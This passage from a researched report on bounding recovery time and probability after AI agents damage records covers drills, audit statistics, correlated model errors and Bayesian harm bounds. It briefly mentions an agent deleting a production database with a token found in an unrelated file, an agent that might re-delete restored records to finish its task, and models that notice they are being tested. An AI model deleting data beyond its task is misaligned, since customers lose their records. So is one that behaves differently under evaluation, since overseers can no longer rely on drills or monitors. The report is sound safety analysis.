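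The main study used two small language models, far weaker than the best of 2026, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between ability and recovery in newer commercial models. A more capable agent could check whether the payment had gone through before retrying. Such checks helped, but they are possible only where the service allows them.

The 47% figure is the closest this research comes to the p in a recovery bound, because it applies to a stated fault and uses a strict definition of success. However, it includes no deadline for recovery, and it averages over tasks that the benchmark's designers chose, whereas the military tests weighted each kind of fault by how often engineers expected it in service.

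### Recovery in real use

Hapuarachchi searched for public evidence that recovery features work outside the laboratory, covering 38 coding agents and agent platforms and 12 research systems, and graded the strongest evidence for each kind of feature in each system. In 128 cases, that evidence was a report from real use. The feature fully recovered the work in 19 of these cases, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45. The other ten were unclear.

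| Feature | Reports from real use | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Undo or rollback | 15 | 1 |
| Logs | 25 | 7 |

None of the logs failed outright, because a record of events let people diagnose the problem and repair it themselves.

Nineteen out of 128 is not a success rate, because in 98 of the cases the users' evidence came only from GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks. The figures therefore have the same bias as news reports of deleted databases. Comparing features is a little more reliable, although people may complain about a failed undo more readily than about an unhelpful log. AI models did the initial grading and Hapuarachchi checked every result, but no second person checked them.

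The gap between research and practice is clearest for compensation. Three research systems had tested it on benchmarks, but none of the 38 products offered it for an agent's external actions. Hapuarachchi, who co-wrote *Robust Agent Compensation*, has an interest in that conclusion. The research systems' papers state 56 recovery guarantees, 12 with a formal definition or proof, but Hapuarachchi found no report of any guarantee working in real use.

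### The missing deadlines

Ding and colleagues' survey of 435 works found that research on agent memory has not adopted recovery time objectives (RTOs) or recovery point objectives (RPOs). Only 27 of the works provide any form of rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's records become corrupt or what resources it requires.

In one proposed test of recovery, testers would deliberately corrupt an agent's records with poisoned entries, outdated facts, half-finished writes and retries under expired permissions. They would then measure how often the agent recovers, how much it loses, and how much time and computing the recovery takes, and compare the results with an objective stated in advance. The test would have to treat irreversible effects separately, because an agent's memory can look correct even after a payment has gone out twice.

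This would supply most of what a recovery bound needs, but it is still a proposal. Ding and colleagues' own pilot study checks whether agents keep the records recovery would depend on. Three systems that stored events as plain text met seven of its 15 requirements, and the ones they missed included logging a rollback. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a recovered agent, which is a harder obstacle.

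Some researchers measure recovery time in a narrower sense. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) measures the time from a tool's failure until the agent resumes correct work, and compares this to a recovery-time objective (RTO). Agents that consulted a language model about each failure took 1 to 2.5 seconds, while a router with alternatives already mapped out took under a millisecond. The paper calls recovery time "effectively infinite" for some unforeseen combinations of failures, in which the system finished its task but silently skipped steps. *MTTR-A* (2025) adapts mean time to repair to groups of agents, treating the correction of faulty reasoning as the repair. By either measure, an agent can recover long before anyone has repaired the harm it caused.

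The Reversibility Classes have an optional entry for an undo window, such as the 48 hours in which Railway's customers can now restore a deleted volume. The window sets how long recovery remains possible, but it doesn't limit how long the recovery takes.

### What the law and public documents require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it and halt it in a safe state. Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Neither article sets a recovery time or a probability of recovery. Both concern the state of the AI system, which can halt safely even after it has deleted a customer's data. Article 15 also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but it doesn't require any figures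 on recovery. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS would not normally count as high-risk.

Public documents about agents rarely describe recovery procedures clearly. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The tools an agent could use were clear in 40 of the 63. Only two, both research papers, clearly described a way to undo or repair an outside effect, and only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge an action. One person coded the sources, which were chosen for their detail. Developers may also have recovery procedures that they don't publish, but customers can't rely on procedures that nobody outside the company has seen.

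Ding and colleagues found that developers' published controls for agent memory usually let users view, edit or switch off what an assistant remembers, but rarely let them reverse an outside action that a wrong memory led to. Lonkar (2026) argues in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that developers should identify irreversible effects before they let an agent run with a new configuration, and should test rollback procedures in advance.

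## What the cases share and what carries over to AI

The eight cases promise different things, and a missed target can lead to anything from a partial refund to a melted core.

| Case | Promise | Event | Clock | Proof | Result of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal IT plans | System back within its RTO, data loss within its RPO | A disruption, often unspecified | Disruption to restart | Exercises, often yearly | A plan of action with milestones |
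| Military repair tests | A mean or percentile of repair time | A fault from the expected mix | Chargeable repair time only | Blind repairs of staged faults | Rejection, redesign and delay |
| Exchange Online | 99.9% uptime each month | Any outage the contract doesn't exclude | User minutes without email | Incident records | A credit of 25% to 100% of the month's fee |
| Payment systems | Restart within two hours, settlement the same day | An "extreme but plausible" disruption | Disruption to restart | A second site, yearly tests and supervisors' reviews | Criticism from supervisors |
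| Nuclear plants | Core cooling throughout the coping time | Loss of the grid and the emergency generators | Loss of power to its return | Engineering analysis and some tests | Core damage |
| Model checking | Recovery within time t with probability p | A state labelled as a failure | Model time from that state | Calculation over every path in the model | A redesign |
| PocketOS | None that covered the loss | An agent's deletion through the API | None set | None | Nothing owed |
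| Reversibility Classes | A label for how reversible an action is | An action that works as requested | None, apart from an optional undo window | Draft labels and small experiments | None specified |

Only the military's percentile test and model checking combine a deadline with a probability. The military test gets its probability from repairs on real equipment, while model checking calculates it from assumed rates. The two AI cases at the bottom have neither a deadline nor a probability.

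### Where the promises differ

Averages suit harm that builds up steadily. If every hour without email costs a company about the same, its yearly loss depends on total downtime, which availability measures. A deadline is more useful when harm jumps at a certain moment, such as when a reactor core overheats or banks close their books for the day. The harm from damaged records often jumps this way too. A wrong account number in a supplier's file does little harm until the evening payment run, and correcting it the next morning doesn't bring the money back. A company can set its deadline by finding out when people or other software will next act on the records.

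Nuclear analysts can estimate the probability of power failures from decades of records, but only for failures common enough to appear in them. Payment operators plan from scenarios, which can include unprecedented attacks, though nobody can say how likely those are. Public records of AI agents' mistakes are too biased to provide frequencies, so developers will have to start from scenarios. This matters less for a bound on recovery than for a bound on harm, because testers can cause the harmful event themselves and don't need to know how often it would otherwise occur. They do need to know how common each kind of event is relative to the others, unless recovery meets the bound for each kind separately.

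Microsoft's credits compensate customers after an outage, whereas a failed repair test keeps poor equipment out of service. Compensation works badly when an AI agent handles other people's records. If the agent wipes a rental firm's bookings, a credit on the software company's hosting bill doesn't help the person waiting for a car. It would be better to remove the agent's write access until the system passes its recovery tests again. Large enough credits would still give vendors a reason to recover quickly.

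### Wording the promise

A recovery promise should specify the events it covers. Otherwise an operator can decide after a bad outage that the promise never covered it, and testers don't know which events to stage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring recovery over a declared list of faults and a declared range of operating conditions, with faults timed to occur at the moments the design is supposed to protect. It cites measurements by Vogel and colleagues that reversed the conclusions of earlier comparisons. In those measurements, a fault's effect depended on the software's configuration, workload, timing and earlier failures. A declared list still leaves out events that nobody thought of.

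Limiting a percentile of recovery times works better than limiting the mean, which can be low despite long outages and becomes infinite if some failures never end. But a 99% bound allows one recovery in 100 to be a day late or never happen, so a company that couldn't survive a permanent loss needs a second, stricter bound on such losses.

Recovery time and data loss need separate limits, since a company may be able to restore an old backup quickly but a recent one only slowly. Testers should count a recovery as a success only if it meets both limits, because if 99% of recoveries meet the time limit and 99% meet the loss limit, as few as 98% may meet both.

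Recovery time should be measured from the harmful change until people can use records that somebody has checked. Measuring from detection would reward a company for not looking for harm. With an AI agent, the starting time can be hard to establish afterwards, particularly if the agent altered values gradually. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, describes a study by theCUBE Research in which 11 of 25 technology and security leaders admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across systems. A company with such gaps can time its recoveries in drills, where testers know when they caused the damage, but may be unable to do so in a real incident.

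### Testing the promise

Whatever the company needs for recovery should keep working when the agent goes wrong. Spare generators that share a cause of failure add much less protection than their number suggests, and an AI agent can be a shared cause of failure for everything its credentials reach. It therefore shouldn't hold credentials that can delete backups or logs. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and agencies in four other countries recommend running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it. Separate copies also have drawbacks. Each is another place from which personal data can leak, and restoring one can bring back records that a customer had asked the company to erase. Ding and colleagues list five rules that should always hold for an agent's stored records, one of which is that deletions must spread to every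 copy.

Testers should deliberately cause failures without warning staff. Staff who know when a drill starts will notice the damage right away, so the drill won't test how quickly they detect a failure. Unannounced drills on live records risk real losses, so testers have to stage the most destructive faults on a realistic copy, where they learn less about how people would react.

A drill's outcome also must not be fixed in advance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the test software by default injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, then allows up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Retries therefore clear 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 89.5%, of the faults. This is a reasonable way to study how unreliable tools affect an agent's work, but the 89.5% follows from the software's settings and doesn't measure recovery.

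A success rate means little without a confidence level. A system that recovers only 86% of the time would still succeed in all 20 of 20 drills about 5% of the time. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested software that translates plain-language descriptions into an engineering modelling language and corrects its errors until a checker accepts the result. All 604 cases eventually passed, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99.51%. The paper rightly limits this claim to cases drawn from the mixture it tested, because a confidence level accounts for bad luck in sampling but not for differences between the test and real use.

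Test results apply only to the system that was tested, and AI agents change much more often than radar sets. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reports the same concern among technology executives. According to Lonkar, a complete rollback may need the earlier configuration, compatible memory formats, the right versions of tools and APIs, feature flags, routing settings and migration steps. An update to any of these, like a change of model, could break a recovery that used to work. Repeating hundreds of drills after every update may cost too much, so a company could run fewer after minor updates if it also lowers the success rate it claims, for example from 99% to 95% after 59 drills without a failure.

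### A specification for an agent that edits company records

Suppose a company lets an AI agent edit its bookings, invoices and customer records. It could adopt this recovery bound:

> Given a harmful change of a listed kind, the company restores an acceptable state within four hours, with at most 15 minutes of legitimate work lost, with probability at least 0.99.

The list might contain five kinds of change.

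| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent drops the bookings table |
| Wrong values | It overwrites the phone numbers of 4,000 customers |
| Wrong customer | It edits accounts that the task didn't concern |
| Access rights | It removes a colleague's permissions |
| Half-finished update | It crashes after changing the invoices but before changing the matching payment records |

Payments, emails and disclosures to outsiders are not on the list because a restore cannot undo them. The company has to prevent them or require approval for each one. The list should cover changes made by sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts. Hapuarachchi cites a user of the coding agent Kilo Code who found that its revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

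A state is acceptable if the harmful change is gone, the legitimate work is present apart from the 15-minute allowance, and the records pass the company's usual checks. An intact backup may not qualify, for instance if it contains what Zhang and Liu describe as a plan with outdated assumptions.

The company also has to decide which parts of the system must match their earlier state. In their tests of the version-control program Git, Waghmare and Sufi compared the branch, the staged changes, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge, but ignored timestamps and some internal records. Their registry had labelled a commit as exactly restorable, but they found that the documented way to undo one doesn't fully restore an unfinished merge. Comparing the files alone could have missed this.

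The four hours include the time it takes to detect a mistake. If the agent works around the clock but only staff can notice its mistakes, and they work eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, the company can't meet the bound. A change made outside working hours can be undone in time only if it happens less than four hours before staff arrive. At best, the company can undo changes in time if they are made during 60 of the week's 168 hours, or 36%. The company therefore needs automatic detection and somebody on call, or it has to stop the agent from editing records when nobody is watching.

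Copying the records every 15 minutes would not be enough to meet the loss limit, because restoring a copy can also erase later work. If the agent does its damage at 10:00 and the company restores the 09:50 copy at noon, staff lose ten minutes of work from before the damage and two hours from after it. To keep the later work, the company needs a log of every change and who made it, so that it can remove only the agent's changes. It could also save the affected records just before each of the agent's edits. Waghmare and Sufi's rules for such copies require the software to confirm, before the action goes ahead, that it has saved the earlier state. If it cannot confirm this, it must treat the action as if no copy existed.

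### How many drills the audit needs

Let q be the true probability that a recovery meets the specification. If n drills are independent, they all succeed with probability qⁿ. An auditor who accepts the system only after a perfect record wants a system with q no better than 0.99 to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07.

The audit therefore needs 299 drills without a failure. For a probability of 0.999, the same formula gives 2,995. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, an approximation that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses for software tests. If each drill takes the full four hours and only one can run at a time, 299 drills take 50 days and 2,995 take over 16 months.

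A perfect record is a harsh requirement, even for a good system. A system with a 0.999 probability of passing each drill has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 299. The auditor can allow some failures by requiring more drills. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the behaviour of software trained by trial and error, calculates that showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 tests if none fail, 77 if one fails and 132 if three fail. This specification needs more drills in each case.

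| Failures allowed | Drills needed | Chance that a system with q = 0.999 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The auditor has to choose the number of allowed failures before the first drill. If a company that fails once in 299 drills is allowed to continue to 473, a system with q = 0.99 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The auditor also has to decide how to divide the drills among the five kinds of change. If the auditor draws them in proportion to how often each kind should occur, a system could reach 99% overall while never recovering from a kind that makes up 1% of events. Requiring 299 drills of each kind without a failure, or 1,495 in total, would prevent this. The confidence stays at 95%, because the system has to pass for every kind. But even a system with q = 0.999 for all five kinds would have only a 22% chance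 of passing all 1,495 drills, so the auditor would probably have to allow a few failures here too.

Proof can replace some of the drills. Suppose engineers prove that the database's change history always allows recovery from 80% of the expected harmful changes. To keep the overall failure rate within 1%, recovery can then fail for up to 5% of the other 20%, and 59 clean drills on those changes are enough to test that. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* gives the general rule that if engineers prove all but a share w of cases, the number of tests needed falls by a factor of 1/w. The proof would have to cover the four-hour and 15-minute limits as well as the restore itself, and it would be only as reliable as the model it uses.

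All these numbers hold only if the drills are independent. Drills that share a backup, a configuration or a staff shift may all succeed for the same reason. If success depends mainly on whether a week's backup is readable, and the auditor runs about 30 drills on each of ten weekly backups, the drills provide evidence closer to that of ten tests than 299. Ten tests without a failure support a recovery probability of only 74%.

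### What a perfect record would establish

After 299 clean drills, the company could say that if its true recovery probability were below 99%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of recovering every time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true probability is above 99%. The claim covers only the listed kinds of change, in the configuration and conditions of the drills, and real harm may differ from staged harm. The drills also don't measure how often the agent does damage. If the agent made 20 harmful changes a year, a system that only just met the 99% bound would fail to recover from one about every five years, and that damage could be permanent.

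The drills also can't show how likely the agent is to do something that isn't on the list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to bound that probability. Testers run the agent on tasks drawn at random from its expected use and record whether each session produces a new kind of failure. The classic Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will produce a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often testers check it, so testers can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. A failure can count as new if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't deal with it, so a company could count every kind of damage that its recovery procedure can't undo.

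New kinds of harm can be rare per session and still make up a large share of the harm. Suppose the agent makes 100 harmful changes in 10,000 sessions, and five of them are each the only example of their kind. The estimated chance of a new kind is then 0.05% per session but 5% per harmful change. If the company can't recover from any new kind, a 99% bound for the listed kinds falls to about 94% for all harmful changes.

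### Exercises and drills so far

Published exercises for AI incidents are mostly discussions. In *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), an exercise from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, an AI support agent at a fictional software company starts changing data across 19 customers. Participants have to act before they know whether the agent has malfunctioned, a customer has tricked it or an outsider is using its credential. The T2 payment system lost most of a day to this kind of uncertainty, so practising for it is useful. But participants don't restore any records, and under the ground rules they aren't graded. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US government agencies, accompanies similar tabletop exercises.

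The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA now recommend drills as well. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including drills and simulations of detection, response, recovery and reporting. The recommendation doesn't specify a number of drills, a deadline or a pass mark. The only practice listed under recovery is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work, which protects against a second incident but doesn't repair the damage from the first.

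Few companies seem to have gone even this far. In theCUBE Research's study, none of the 19 leaders with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without human involvement, but only four of all 25 leaders (16%) had tested an AI incident scenario. A study supported by Rubrik, which sells recovery software, found that 30% of organisations had robust, tested ways to roll back an agent's harmful actions, according to a press release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because four out of 25 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 5% to 36%. Neither figure measures how many tests the companies ran or passed.

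Even a single test can expose a wrong assumption. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* reports that several security chiefs who tested a kill switch found that some AI services couldn't stop immediately and needed a series of isolation steps. Under the specification above, the time spent on those steps would count toward the four hours.

Software can run hundreds of drills with little effort. The UndoBench study of lost confirmations ran 2,880 trials with a fault, almost ten times the 299 this audit needs, because a program staged the faults and scored the results. Drills that depend on people are much harder to repeat. Running 299 unannounced drills would take nearly six years at one a week, and if they ran daily, staff would expect them.

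Testing the automatic and human parts separately doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the company wants a tested 99% bound, and allows one hour for people to notice the damage and decide what to do and three hours for software to restore the records. If 2,995 automated drills without a failure show that the restore succeeds in time with probability 0.999, people can miss their one-hour limit at most 0.9% of the time, and showing that takes 332 drills without a failure. The company will therefore probably have to automate detection and the decision to restore as well.

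## Where the assumptions fail for AI

A company that automates detection and restoration will probably use AI for both, so its repairs may depend on the same model that caused the damage. AI weakens or breaks six assumptions behind recovery practices in other fields, some only for certain kinds of harm.

### Failures that change faster than the records

Nuclear analysts' recovery curves, the military's mix of staged faults, and deadlines learned from trial runs all depend on the next failure resembling the recorded ones. Johnson and Ma could use data on grid losses going back to 1997, even though recovery times had lengthened since then. For AI services, records from a year ago may already be misleading.

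Ookla, which measures network performance, analysed 3.72 million problem reports from US users (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had a combined total of six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. An analyst who assumed that the first six were independent events occurring at a steady rate would have been 95% confident that the quarterly average was below 12.

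The count probably overstates the change. Ookla took each median over the whole period, so a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more often later in the period even if it didn't fail more often. Claude alone accounted for 39 of the 51 days. But growth is also a change in use, and a recovery plan sized for last year's customers may now be too slow.

The kinds of failure change too. Deployflow (2026), a consultancy that sells failover between AI providers, lists 48 Claude incidents between August 12 and late October. In mid-August most affected the models, while later in the month more affected logins and connections to other services. A customer who planned to switch to another model would have been ready for the earlier incidents but not the later ones. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such shifts to continue because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations,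 the worst of which have no record.

The best reply is that recovery depends more on the damage than on its cause. Restoring a deleted bookings table takes the same steps whichever model deleted it, so old drills may still count after an update, provided the new model can't reach anything that the old one couldn't, such as the backups. If old drills didn't count, the company would rarely have a current test result. Running the 299 drills one after another takes 50 days, so a company that changed models every three months would spend over half its time retesting. However, the argument doesn't cover kinds of damage that nobody has thought to list.

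### An agent that responds to the test

An AI agent may respond to a test or to a repair, unlike the radar in military repair tests, where testers only had to hide the faulty part from the technician. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. The sample-size formula assumes the same chance of success in drills and in ordinary use. If an agent acts differently in drills, a clean record may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use, however many drills there are. Bengio adds in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that bad behaviour in a safety test reveals a problem, but a dangerous system may still behave well in one.

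Recovery drills can mostly avoid this difficulty, because they don't have to involve the agent. Testers can have an ordinary script delete the table or overwrite the phone numbers, then time how long the company takes to restore them. The script can't imitate an agent that keeps working during the repair. Such an agent might find that the records it deleted are back and delete them again to finish its task. The company can close most of this gap by withdrawing the agent's access before restoring anything and counting the time this takes toward its four hours.

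### One model in many places

Spare generators, second sites and double checks give their full protection only if failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues mention another use of redundancy, in which a group of different AI models screens for malicious inputs. If two monitors each miss one harmful action in 100 and their misses are independent, one in 10,000 gets past both. But if 30% of the actions that get past the first monitor also get past the second, about one in 333 gets past both.

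AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. However, the random baseline doesn't account for some wrong answers being more plausible than others, and these figures don't show how often two models are wrong at once.

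*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they had in common was not knowing the answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated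 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models' behaviour is related and checking the result against real failures, because the number of providers can overstate how diverse a system is.

Companies can also lose several models at once. According to Deployflow, all five current Claude models failed together for 30 minutes on October 25, 2026. Having a second provider would have helped then, but it doesn't always help. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that three providers had trouble at the same time on September 3. The providers identified no common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence.

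The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announces a study, carried out with Zurich Insurance, of how such failures could spread between companies. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) says the study separates concentration risk, in which many companies depend on one supplier, from correlation risk, in which different systems keep running but make similar mistakes. The ESRB (2025), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, describes both dangers in finance. The distinction matters for recovery because a company can get around one supplier's outage by switching to another, but if the problem is a shared mistake, the new supplier's system may repeat it. The study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen.

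Shared failures also create queues for repair. Suppose an update leads agents at 200 companies to delete their databases on the same morning, and one host holds all the backups. If each restore takes half an hour, as PocketOS's did, and the host can run five at a time, it finishes 40 in four hours. The other 160 companies miss a four-hour deadline, even if each had passed every drill when restoring alone.

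The team repairing a failed model may itself rely on that model. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company uses Claude as the first responder when its system for building and testing software fails. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, an Anthropic reliability engineer, says that he now turns to Claude before his monitoring dashboards. His biography includes the joke that when Claude goes down, he has to fix it without Claude.

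Suppose a team has a 99.5% chance of restoring records in time with its AI tool and a 60% chance without it. If the tool is unavailable in 1% of drills, the team succeeds in 99.1% of them, which meets a 99% bound. In an incident that also has a 50% chance of disabling the tool, the team's chance of success falls to about 80%.

A working AI tool can still give the wrong diagnosis. When Claude's servers lose a cache of saved computations, they must repeat a lot of work, so load and errors rise together. Palcuie says that Claude kept blaming a shortage of servers when the cause was the lost cache. He has corrected it six or seven times. Such a misdiagnosis could delay a repair by hours, as the suspicion of a corrupt database did at T2.

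The best reply is that people still run incident response at Anthropic, as Palcuie also reports. A company can hold some drills with its AI tools switched off and promise only the success rate it achieves in those drills. Regular drills of this kind would also help engineers keep the skill of working without AI, which Palcuie worries they will lose once AI handles the easier incidents that used to train them.

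### Harm with no earlier state to restore

Backups, rollbacks and recovery point objectives (RPOs) all depend on an earlier state that somebody can restore. Nobody can restore a person who has died. After a disclosure, a company can delete the message but not what the recipient has learned. The published weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are just as hard to withdraw. If 100 people have downloaded them and each deletes their copy with probability 99%, independently, the chance that no copy remains is 37%. With 1,000 downloads, it is 0.004%.

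When a harm cannot be undone, as with a death, the probability of recovery, p, is zero at every deadline. The yearly probability of unrecovered harm, h(1 − p), then equals h, the yearly probability that the harm happens. Paying the victim's family compensates them but does not undo the harm, and recovery drills cannot raise p.

A company can't undo the disclosure of a password, but it can make the password useless by changing it. The token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file could be replaced in the same way. Suppose strangers find and use an exposed key after six hours on average, at a constant rate. A company that replaces the key within 15 minutes prevents its use 96% of the time, while one that takes four hours does so only 51% of the time. So a deadline that suits a bookings table can be far too long for a key. Replacement doesn't help with a leaked medical record, because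 the information itself needed to stay secret.

### People who never agreed to the deadline

NIST's method asks the owner of a business process how long an outage the organisation can accept. The answer is reasonable only if the organisation bears most of the loss. Suppose that the ability to recover within t hours costs an operator k/t per incident, and that each hour of downtime costs it c. Its total cost is

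k/t + ct,

which is lowest when t = √(k/c). If k is $144,000 and c is $1,000, the operator should aim for 12 hours. If customers and others lose a further $8,000 an hour, including their losses changes the answer to √(144,000/9,000), or four hours. The operator's deadline is three times too long, even though it calculated its own costs correctly.

At PocketOS, some of the loss fell on people who arrived to collect rental cars and had never heard of the software company or its host. Insurance could in principle shift such losses back to the responsible companies through premiums. But insurers need to know who is responsible, and Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* lists unclear accountability across complex supply chains among the emerging risks of AI. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a reinsurance broker's warning that coverage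 gaps leave companies that deploy AI exposed. Both firms do business in this market and are warning about possible losses, so their warnings are weak evidence of who actually pays.

An outside body can set the deadline instead, as regulators did for payment systems. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide which risks are acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation. Liability rules could also charge the operator for the missing $8,000 an hour. Either approach could correct a deadline that is too long, but somebody would still have to represent people who can't be identified in advance. Some of those people might not accept any delay.

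### Harm that nobody notices

Incident records leave out harm that nobody has noticed. This matters little for obvious outages, but AI can fail while it appears to work. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes a company postmortem on three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers from August to early September 2025. Users could still get answers, so the problem would not have shown up in a measure of availability.

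Deployflow describes a fault that stopped Claude from reading Google calendars for almost 56 hours in October 2026. Anthropic posted its first public notice 53 hours after the fault began, so the repair took about two and a half hours if measured from that notice. Engineers may have known earlier, but a customer who relied on the status page would not have learned of the fault until it was nearly over.

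Undetected harm can make the real recovery rate much lower than the measured one. If a company notices 90% of harmful changes in time and recovers from 99% of those within its deadline, it recovers from 89% of all harmful changes, but it records a rate of 99%.

Testers can estimate the share of errors that reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose they plant 100 wrong values in a copy of the records, and reviewers find 80 of them along with 40 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the copy held about 50 real errors and about ten remain. An agent's mistakes may be more plausible than the planted ones, in which case more than ten remain. Regularly comparing the records with ones the agent can't alter, such as bank statements, would limit how long some kinds of error could stay hidden.

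### Can a verified world model replace failure statistics?

Several of these problems come from relying on past failures, and guaranteed safe AI appears to avoid them. An engineer can calculate the load that would break a bridge without breaking one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They contrast this with ChatGPT, whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of its release even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

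The world model can be safe without being precise. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways a person might behave and requiring the safety specification to hold for each one, though this forbids some harmless actions. They also allow one system to combine world models of different quality. For example, a company could model its database closely and its customers only loosely.

The main objection is that the resulting probability applies only within the model. Suppose engineers prove that, in their model, recovery within four hours has a probability of 99.9%. To claim 99% for the real system, they need the model to hold in at least 99.1% of recoveries, since 0.99/0.999 is 0.991. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing would take 332 recoveries, with the model holding in every one. Testing the 99% bound directly takes 299 drills, all completed within four hours. A proof therefore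 saves testing only if engineers have other grounds to trust the model, as they may for a well-studied database.

Harm that the model treated as almost impossible also undermines any recovery guarantee proved in the same model. Suppose engineers give their model a 1% chance of being wrong. If it is right, harm has a yearly probability of one in 10,000, and if it is wrong, one in ten. Once harm has occurred, the probability that the model is wrong is

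(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 91%.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a model good enough for an attacker to carry out one plan need not cover every plan, as a defender's must. They are right to reply that every safety method rests on assumptions, but that doesn't make all methods equally reliable. A drill with a real restore also rests on assumptions, yet it would expose an unreadable backup that is wrongly recorded as readable in the model.

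### Bounding harm one action at a time

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a system that would keep many theories of how the world works instead of relying on a single trusted world model. It would check each action just before the agent takes it.

Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the system updates as data arrives. The system ranks the theories from most to least probable and lists each one whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It blocks an action if the chance of harm under any listed theory exceeds a threshold.

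| Theory | Current probability | Share used to decide whether it stays | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 26% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 30% |

In this invented example, the estimated chance of harm is 1% if α is 10%, which removes theory C, and 30% if α is 4%, which keeps it. If the threshold for the estimated chance of harm is 5%, the choice of α determines whether the agent may act.

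Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true chance of harm, whatever the action and however long the system runs. The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If it doesn't, its share stays above α, because the combined probability it is divided by can't exceed 1. The true theory therefore stays on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

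This guarantee doesn't require future data to resemble past data, so it addresses changing failures better than a recovery curve does. But it applies only if the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero.

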